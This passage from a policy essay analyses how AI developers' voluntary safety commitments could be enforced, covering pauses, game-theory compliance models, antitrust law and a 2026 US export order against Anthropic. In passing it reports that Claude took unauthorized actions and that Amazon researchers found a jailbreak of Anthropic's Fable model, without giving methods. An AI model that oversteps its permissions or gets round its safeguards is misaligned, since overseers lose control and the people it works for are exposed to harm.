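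OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation to prevent this kind of error, but it does the confirming itself. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could correct their estimates. Without one, a release clause works best against an obvious violation, such as a rival publishing a dangerous model's files, and worst when the two companies' safeguards are nearly equal.

*The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay about Anthropic's 2026 policy, objects that a commitment the company controls can become negotiable when it is most needed. That is true of the new conditional promises, but the earlier, stricter promise did not hold either. Anthropic rewrote it before the situation it feared had occurred, rather than waiting to use the release clause in the footnote. A company that invokes a release clause with a narrow trigger and a duty to publish is at least easier to judge than one that rewrites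 its promise, because outsiders can see which condition it claims has been met.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, it will extend the delay.

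The announced terms did not require any rival to do the same. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and presented them alongside proposals for legislation. The appendix on competitors did not require the delay, but Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic had chosen to pause alone within a year of giving up its promise to do so.

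Similar pauses had happened earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. During its slowdown, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI later held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as the company confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

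These cases suggest that a developer can slow down and stay competitive even if its rivals do not. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. There was no sign that investors punished the company for waiting, though one day's trading is weak evidence and they may have been reacting to something else.

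The delay is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a long pause while a rival overtook it. Anthropic also has full control over when the delay ends, because it has not tied the restart to a published test or an outside evaluator's approval. It could therefore begin training in January with its security problems unsolved without breaking the promise it made in November.

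## When does the threat of intervention make compliance worthwhile?

A release clause deters a breach only if the developer values its rivals' restraint enough. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, provides a way to calculate that threshold.

The relevant game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI developers in the summer of 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signers acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. The payoffs and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative and do not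 estimate any real company's position.

### When companies can only stop cooperating

Suppose two developers have promised each other to test every model thoroughly before release. Each earns a payoff c in every year that both comply. A developer that breaches the promise while the other complies earns d in that year, because it releases its model sooner. If the other developer then ends cooperation for good, both earn p in every later year. Because d is larger than c and p is smaller than c, the developer that breaches earns more than it would by complying in the year of the breach, but less in every later year.

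The remaining symbol, δ (delta), is the weight a developer puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. A developer with a δ of 0.9 treats $100 next year as worth $90 now. Permanent compliance is then worth c/(1 − δ) in total, while a breach is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as breach if:

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The numerator is the extra payoff in the year of the breach, and the denominator is the fall in payoff after cooperation ends. With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so the developers comply if δ is at least 0.5. A developer with a δ of 0.9 would get a total of 30 from complying and 14 from a breach.

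Doubt about whether the two companies will still be competing next year lowers δ. If the same developer puts the chance of that at only 50%, its effective δ falls to 0.45, so it will breach. Executives who expect one company to win outright within a year or two therefore have much less reason to keep a promise to their rivals.

### When one breach could win the race

In this simple version of the game, the injured developer can always punish a breach. In a race, punishment may come too late, because a developer that skips its tests might use the months it saves to automate its own research and then pull so far ahead that its rivals' behaviour hardly affects it.

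Let h be the probability that the others can still punish the breach. With probability 1 − h they cannot, and the developer that broke its promise earns d every year from then on. The condition for compliance becomes:

δh ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

With the same payoffs and an h of 0.5, compliance would require a δ of at least 1, so the agreement fails for any developer that values next year even slightly less than this one. Patience normally helps cooperation because a patient developer cares more about a long punishment. Here it also cares more about a long reward from breach, and the two effects offset each other. At a δ of 0.9, compliance is worth 30 and breach is worth 32, and the difference is 2 at every δ below 1. To restore compliance at a δ of 0.9, h would have to rise to about 0.56.

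Nobody knows the true value of h. Leading American developers have rarely been more than a few months apart, which suggests that rivals can still respond to most breaches. But a developer acts on its own estimate of h, so if its executives believe that automated research will soon make a lead permanent, they will behave as if h were low, even if they are wrong.

### Punishment that hurts the punisher

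The threat to end cooperation has another weakness, which is that carrying it out also lowers the injured developer's own payoff, from 3 to 1 in the example. After a year of this, the developer that broke its promise could propose starting again, and both would gain by agreeing. If a company expects its rivals to forgive it in this way, the threat does little to deter it from breaking its promise.

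Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studies agreements in which the countries responsible for punishing a defector would rather punish it than renegotiate. He finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation on these terms. Depending on the problem, the limit can range from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

Suppose six companies, the number that signed the White House accord, make a commitment. Each company's compliance costs it 11 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of the six, including itself. If all six comply, each gets 24 − 11 = 13. If one leaves, it gets 20 at no cost, and the other five still get 20 − 11 = 9 each. Those five would get nothing if they all stopped too, so they keep complying, and the company that left gains 7.

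Now suppose that the benefit is only 2. Full compliance gives each company 12 − 11 = 1. If one leaves, the other five would get 10 − 11 = −1 by continuing, so they stop. The company that left then gets 0 instead of 1, so it has a reason to stay. The agreement holds when it is worth 6 in total to the companies, even though it unravels when it is worth 78. This matches Barrett's general finding that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

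Barrett warns against carelessly applying his results to other settings. If the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce, so the agreement does not have to be self-enforcing. If the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly. AI developers could be in either position, depending on how competition law treats their agreement.

### Adding a stronger party

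A government can punish a developer without lowering its own safety standards, and its legal powers do not disappear when the developer pulls ahead of its rivals. The developer's decision then depends on four quantities. Let g be its gain from the breach, q the chance that someone detects the breach, s the chance that the stronger party steps in after detection, and L the loss that the stronger party imposes. Compliance pays if:

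q · s · L ≥ g

A hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $60 billion and could gain $1 billion by releasing a model without the promised tests. It has an even chance of being detected, so q is 0.5. The table compares three possible losses.

| Loss imposed (L) | Expected loss if step-in is certain (q × L) | Chance of step-in needed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $0.5 million | No chance is high enough |
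| $1.8 billion fine (3% of turnover) | $0.9 billion | No chance is high enough |
| $3 billion from a blocked release | $1.5 billion | At least 0.67 |

The $1.8 billion fine does not deter the breach, even though it is nearly twice the gain, because half of all breaches go undetected. If independent evaluators inside the company raised q to 0.8, the expected loss would be up to $1.44 billion, and the fine would deter if s were at least 0.69. The $1 million fine is too small for better detection to help. Even if detection and intervention were certain, it would deter only breaches that gain the company $1 million or less.

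Blocking a release has another advantage over a capped fine because the penalty grows with the model's value. If a model is twice as valuable, the developer gains roughly twice as much by rushing it out, but it also loses roughly twice as much if the government blocks it, while the maximum fine stays the same. However, the government can only block a release that has not yet happened, so q has to be the chance of detecting the breach before the release.

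### Using the threat of a law

Governments can also use the prospect of legislation to obtain voluntary commitments in the first place. Economists have developed the theory mainly for pollution, and the standard reference is Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In this kind of model, a regulator and a company bargain over how much the company will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, there is some chance that the legislature will impose a stricter requirement. The company accepts any voluntary effort that costs no more than the expected cost of legislation.

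Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write this as a formal condition. For a company that has done nothing beforehand, it comes to:

C(v) ≤ m · C(e)

Here v is the voluntary effort, e is the effort the law would require, C is the cost of effort, and m is the chance that the law passes. Suppose that cost rises with the square of effort, that complying with the law would cost a company $100 million, and that m is 25%. The expected cost of the law is then $25 million. Half the required effort would also cost $25 million, a quarter of the full cost, so half is the most the company will offer. If cost rose in proportion to effort, the company would offer at most a quarter.

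The company may end up doing less than this maximum, because the regulator would also accept less than half the statutory effort to gain certainty and avoid the work of getting a law passed. The final figure depends on who bargains better. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a higher chance of legislation generally leads to more voluntary effort, and that an agreement is less likely with several companies than with one, because each may try to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing.

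*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models the chance of legislation as the result of a political contest rather than as a fixed number. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company can weaken the threat by improving its conduct a little before negotiations begin, because the regulator then has less to gain from a law.

To continue the example, suppose the company voluntarily makes 20% of the statutory effort, at a cost of $4 million, and that this already secures 36% of the law's public benefit. If the regulator pushes for the law in proportion to the remaining benefit, the chance of legislation falls from 25% to 16%. The company then expects to pay 16% of $100 million plus 84% of $4 million, or $19.36 million. That amount would cover 44% of the statutory effort, so the most the company will agree to falls from 50% to 44%. Early voluntary action therefore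 weakens the eventual agreement. This effect disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, and it reverses if the regulator can only legislate and never negotiates an agreement.

Political scientists say that companies that regulate themselves under the threat of legislation work in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means a government's power to impose rules. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental policy in Europe and found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. Laboratory experiments on water pollution by Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, partly support this. Their results depended heavily on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could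 talk to one another.

A believable threat can also undermine a voluntary process. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes how companies that combine road and rail freight agreed in 1997 on the outline of a common European container. In 2003 the European Commission hinted at tough legislation if the wider industry did not adopt a common standard. The industry took the hint seriously, and the voluntary process began to fail almost immediately. Meyer argues that the threat opened a technical process to political dispute. Canal and sea operators, for example, preferred a narrower container and could have ignored a voluntary standard much more easily than a compulsory one. A standard for AI audits written by a few large developers could face the same problem if other companies expected it to become law.

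This reasoning better explains why a company would sign an agreement than why it would keep one. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company carries out the effort it agreed to, and the regulator promises not to make further rules. A real developer could sign, wait for the government to drop its bill, and then stop complying. To prevent this, the government has to keep the threat available after the signing. A step-in rule can do so by making a breach trigger intervention.

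### Strict enforcement and wide participation

Companies can refuse to sign an agreement that would punish them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an effective climate treaty must attract broad participation, make its members comply, and require large cuts in emissions. A treaty can easily achieve one or two of these at the expense of the rest. Nearly every country joined the United Nations' framework convention on climate change and complied perfectly, but it did not require anyone to reduce emissions.

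The Kyoto Protocol required some countries to reduce emissions, but it had problems with both participation and compliance. The United States stayed out. Canada and Japan then refused to ratify without generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Granting that credit kept them in but weakened the treaty, and Canada still missed its target by a wide margin. Barrett considers trade restrictions as a way to enforce such a treaty, but doubts that countries would see restrictions strong enough to work as credible or legitimate.

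Other research suggests that the trade-off is less severe. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* covers more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no such effect. Countries may accept enforcement most readily in treaties they already expect to obey, however, so adding penalties to a demanding agreement could still reduce membership. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that for many problems the trade-off arises only if all members must adopt the same level of policy. An AI agreement could therefore place heavier duties on developers of the most capable models without driving away smaller companies.

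Another solution is to make membership valuable. Barrett's example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members get favourable access to one another's markets. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to take effect. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because it would have lost too much.

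A government could copy this by reserving some of its contracts for developers that accept a step-in rule. The steel case is less encouraging, because the United States kept its tariffs until the threatened penalty was imminent. Barrett suspects that the long wait for a penalty is why it was willing to break the rules at all. A developer that could delay a penalty that long might release several new models in the meantime.

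### Why a developer might not believe the threat

In the formula above, s is the chance that the stronger party steps in after it learns of a breach. A firmly worded clause can raise this chance only by a limited amount, because the stronger party will still weigh its own interests before stepping in. The European Union had good reason to act against the steel tariffs because they hurt its own producers, but a government may have much weaker reasons to act against an AI developer.

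A government may depend on the developer it threatens to stop. A department that runs on a company's models would lose them if the government shut the company down. Suppose blocking a release would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm but cost the government $2 billion in disrupted services and lost tax revenue. A government that counts only those costs and benefits will not act, and the developer can predict this. The developer can also protect itself by selling the government more services, since each new contract makes intervention more expensive. Dependence can extend beyond government contracts. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, along with a record one-third of American wealth. An official who orders a leading developer to stop might therefore be blamed for a market crash.

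The government may also want AI developed quickly. According to Axios, American policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In that case, the government shares the developer's temptation to break the safety commitment and may be relieved when the developer does. This does not make s zero, since Axios also reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. The administration's response to a breach may depend on whether it sees an immediate threat to security or a more distant risk.

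A government willing to act may still have only one sanction, which may be too drastic to use. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. This would be politically impossible except in extraordinary cases, so the station can safely ignore most of the regulator's demands. Criminal law has the same problem, because juries may refuse to convict if the penalty seems excessive.

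Under the formula, a smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if the government is more likely to impose it. Suppose a government could shut down a developer, which would cost the company $50 billion, but there is only a 1% chance that it would. With q at 0.5, the expected loss is $0.25 billion. If the government would instead block a release, at a cost of $3 billion, with a 70% chance, the expected loss at the same q is $1.05 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion gain.

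Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is an "enforcement pyramid". A regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, and then moves through civil fines, criminal prosecution and a temporary shutdown to the permanent loss of a licence. It uses the milder measures most often, and returns to them when the company starts cooperating again. A company that resists a small penalty can expect a larger one that the regulator could plausibly impose. The company also has trouble working out which penalty it faces, which gives the regulator some room to bluff. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can rely on persuasion because they have both severe penalties and a range of milder ones.

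Starting with persuasion also helps inspectors detect problems. Braithwaite watched inspections of nursing homes and coal mines, and saw managers quietly point inspectors to problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers learned little. Safety staff at an AI developer might also talk to an evaluator who seems likely to help them win an internal argument. They would have less reason to talk if the evaluator's reports never led to penalties.

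The pyramid works best when a regulator deals with the same company repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a company that cares only about profit and meets the regulator once. A developer that expects a single breach to decide the race is in much the same position, and it may have released its model before a warning letter arrives. Ayres and Braithwaite add that governments cannot afford to go straight to punishment except for the most serious offences. This is less of a problem with frontier AI, because there are few developers to watch and the possible harm is severe. For these companies, a government could start higher up the pyramid, with a short hold on the release while it checks for a breach.

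## Can AI developers enforce an agreement on one another?

Developers would depend less on a government's willingness to act if they could enforce an agreement on one another. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four developers seemed ready to try. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and his main rivals publicly agreed within nine hours.

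### What the companies promised in September 2026

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, who would check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. He wrote that some forms of coordination on pace would be legally difficult and need government support.

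*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), replied after about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

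Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, the only commitment that outsiders could check, while Musk and Hassabis only endorsed an idea. None of the three rivals named a rate of progress, a limit on computing power or a release that he would postpone, so each company could continue at full speed without contradicting its leader. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

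### A scheme for pausing together

An enforceable agreement would need much more detail. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose one possible design in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would then study the capability, add protections, and resume work once they met agreed safety thresholds.

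The scheme has four versions, which differ in what holds a developer to the pause. The last column of the table follows *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), which examines the scheme under US competition law.

| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
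| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Lower than for a joint contract, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

In most versions of the scheme, developers have a reason to test less thoroughly, since a company that finds a dangerous capability stops its own work as well as everyone else's. A shared auditor reduces this problem because the developer no longer runs the tests. The scheme also puts leaders at a disadvantage, because a company a year behind has no similar model to pause and can keep working and catch up while they wait. Leaders may therefore refuse to sign unless they expect pauses to be short.

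Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A step-in rule also has these parts, but Anthropic's list leaves out who would penalize a developer that kept going.

### Contracts and deposits

A contract is the most obvious way to add a penalty. If four developers sign a contract to pause and one releases a model during the pause, the others can sue. They would have to detect the breach themselves, which is easy for a public release but very hard for training inside a data centre. A judge or arbitrator would then decide who was right.

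Courts usually order the losing side to pay money, which works better for a promise to donate than for a promise to pause. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to donate a share of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. If the company refused, a court could order it to pay, and the beneficiaries would get exactly what it had promised. If a company broke a promise to pause, money would be a poor substitute because the dangerous model would stay in use.

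Damages would probably also be too small to deter a breach, because they compensate the parties to a contract only for their own losses. Suppose a developer gains $1 billion from an early release, and its rivals prove they lost $300 million in sales. The developer pays them and keeps $700 million. It owes nothing under the contract for the danger to the public, who did not sign it.

Instead of awarding money, a court can order the developer to stop. American judges do this only when money would be an inadequate remedy, but they are more willing to forbid an act than to supervise one, so a promise not to release a model has a reasonable chance of being enforced. But the order has to come before the release, so the rivals would need to learn of the plan, gather evidence about tests they have never seen, and persuade a judge, perhaps within a few days.

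The developers could avoid some of this delay by each placing money in escrow with a neutral holder. The hypothetical developer from the earlier examples has a turnover of $60 billion, would gain $1 billion from a breach and has an even chance of being detected. It would have to deposit at least $2 billion, or about twelve days' sales. The holder pays out when the arbitrator finds a breach, so nobody has to decide whether punishing the developer is worth the trouble, as a government would, which is the main weakness of a government's threat.

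American courts may not enforce a large deposit, because they generally reject a sum fixed in advance if it is out of proportion to the likely loss. A developer about to forfeit $2 billion over a $300 million loss to its rivals would certainly make this argument. Rivals who stand to receive the deposit gain by accusing an innocent company, but they have less reason to look for breaches if the money goes to a charity instead. No deposit of a practical size would deter a developer that expected to win the race by breaching the agreement.

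### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could detect breaches that rivals cannot see. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received the promised access, including internal tools comparable to those its own risk teams use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

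If METR exposes a breach, the company will be embarrassed and perhaps face pressure from customers, investors or officials. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can give orders. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that there are also more bank examiners. He argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

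Rivals also need to learn enough from the evaluators to act. A separate METR review, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, shows why this is difficult. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

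That worry is reasonable, and it would apply to any agreement in which developers receive one another's results. A shared evaluator could avoid this by reporting only whether each company had complied, but the others would then have to trust its judgement without seeing the evidence. They might do so for a duty to run a particular test, but compliance with a duty to keep below a certain pace would be much harder to judge.

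### Expulsion from an industry body

Developers could also expel a company from a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The other members or the body's staff would have to notice the breach, and the members would vote. The expelled company would lose some of its reputation and its access to any warnings that members share. This is a small loss compared with a lead over competitors, and a careless developer without those warnings could become more dangerous. The penalty would be much heavier if customers or insurers dealt only with members, or if the body could license developers, as in proposals for an industry self-regulator.

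Competition law limits how heavy a penalty AI developers can impose on one another. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. Expulsion could still be automatically illegal if the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. An industry body is therefore legally safest when expulsion does the member little harm.

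### Why a joint slowdown differs from a shared warning

The same law creates a larger obstacle to the agreement itself. Two bakeries that warn each other about contaminated flour still compete for every customer. If they instead agree to bake fewer loaves, customers face shortages and higher prices, even if the bakers mean well.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so it does not violate this section. When competitors do agree, courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition under the "rule of reason". But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop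 developing and releasing products.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about a pause that follows a failed test, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that joined such a pause could still face years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

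Sharing safety information is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq compares these exchanges to sharing incident reports and flaws in AI models. It treats discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier. The two kinds of information can overlap, because a developer that tells its rivals about a failed safety test also reveals that its next release may be late.

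The notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A court that found the agreement illegal would not enforce it, so the damages and deposits described above would probably be worthless. Felstead argues elsewhere that even OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a careful developer that is ahead, and to assist it, could raise the same problem, because that developer would presumably have to agree to the help.

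### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Buist v. Anthropic). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent individuals in the United States who have bought subscriptions since 12 September. They seek damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing power or release dates. The order would still let each company take its own safety measures.

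The plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked documents. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes the sequence at the centre of their case. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies saw their conduct as coordination, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask publicly whether cooperation is lawful.

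The plaintiffs still have to show what the companies agreed to do. Social media posts in favour of pacing do not specify a speed, and several weeks of joint work could mean anything from comparing test methods to planning releases. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled may also make it harder to argue that subscribers received a slower-improving product.

The case has so far produced a procedural ruling, which did not settle whether the companies had an unlawful agreement. SpaceXAI invoked arbitration and tried to separate itself from the other defendants, but the judge denied the separation, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) on 16 November. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay as a unilateral step, the kind of decision the plaintiffs say they do not oppose.

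### Do developers need an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning trying to keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who held those posts under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

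Legal doubt can deter cooperation even when a court would eventually allow it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 joint evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic used only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Friendly statements by officials remove only part of the doubt. Government guidance affects which cases the agencies bring, and judges may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. The Buist plaintiffs sued without any agency's support.

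Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of cooperation as the same. For shared tests and warnings, the officials are probably right that existing law is adequate. A cautious company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", which explains how the department would apply the law to its proposal. For a joint pause, Felstead has the better argument. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend the act to permit temporary, reviewable restrictions with specific safety triggers. This could protect a pause after a failed test without allowing companies to negotiate their overall pace of development.

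### Could a supplier or a leading developer be the stronger party?

A supplier could penalize an AI developer much more heavily than an industry body could. Frontier AI depends on a short chain of companies. Felstead notes that ASML has a near-total monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology used to print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced semiconductors. Cloud companies rent out computers that contain Nvidia's chips.

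How quickly a refusal to supply a developer affects it depends on the supplier. If a chip maker stopped deliveries, the developer would still have its existing chips, so the refusal would hinder its next data centre more than its next release. A cloud provider could halt a training run the same day. But some developers, including Google and Meta, have their own data centres, and others could protect themselves by spreading their work among several providers.

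Suppliers can see how much computing power a customer buys, but not whether it has tested a model properly. They also have little reason to enforce a slowdown. Nvidia and the cloud companies earn more when developers train more, so a slowdown would reduce their sales even if every developer complied. A provider that cut off a large developer would also disrupt every business that relied on that developer's models.

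Google has a different conflict of interest. It supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested in it, but the two companies also compete. If Google suspended Anthropic's access to that computing power over a safety breach, some of Anthropic's customers might switch to Google's models.

Refusing access to a model is a weaker sanction against a frontier developer than against a company with no comparable model of its own. In August 2025, Wired reported, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching terms that bar customers from using it to build competing products. OpenAI released GPT-5 within about a week.

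A leading developer has an even clearer conflict of interest when it judges its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. The proposal could still be sincere, since the leader also gives up revenue by waiting. But a leader that accuses a rival might not always know whether its own motive is safety or advantage.

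A supplier would be more useful if it carried out the penalty and left the decision to someone else. A cloud contract could require the provider to suspend new training when an independent evaluator certified a breach. The provider could impose a penalty, which METR cannot, and would rely on the evaluator for the knowledge it lacks. Separate contracts would lower the legal risk, though Felstead warns that they can still work like a joint restraint if they share an auditor. Providers would also be tempted to win customers by leaving the clause out. If they all agreed to include it, they could face an antitrust claim of their own, but a government could require it of all of them.

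## How can the US government step in without a new law?

US agencies can force a developer to withdraw a model, although no federal law requires approval before a release. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026, using export-control powers that Congress granted with other technologies in mind. Agencies can also run voluntary tests, act against deceptive claims and cancel contracts. Few of these powers depend on whether a company has kept its safety promises.

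### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

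Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

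The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

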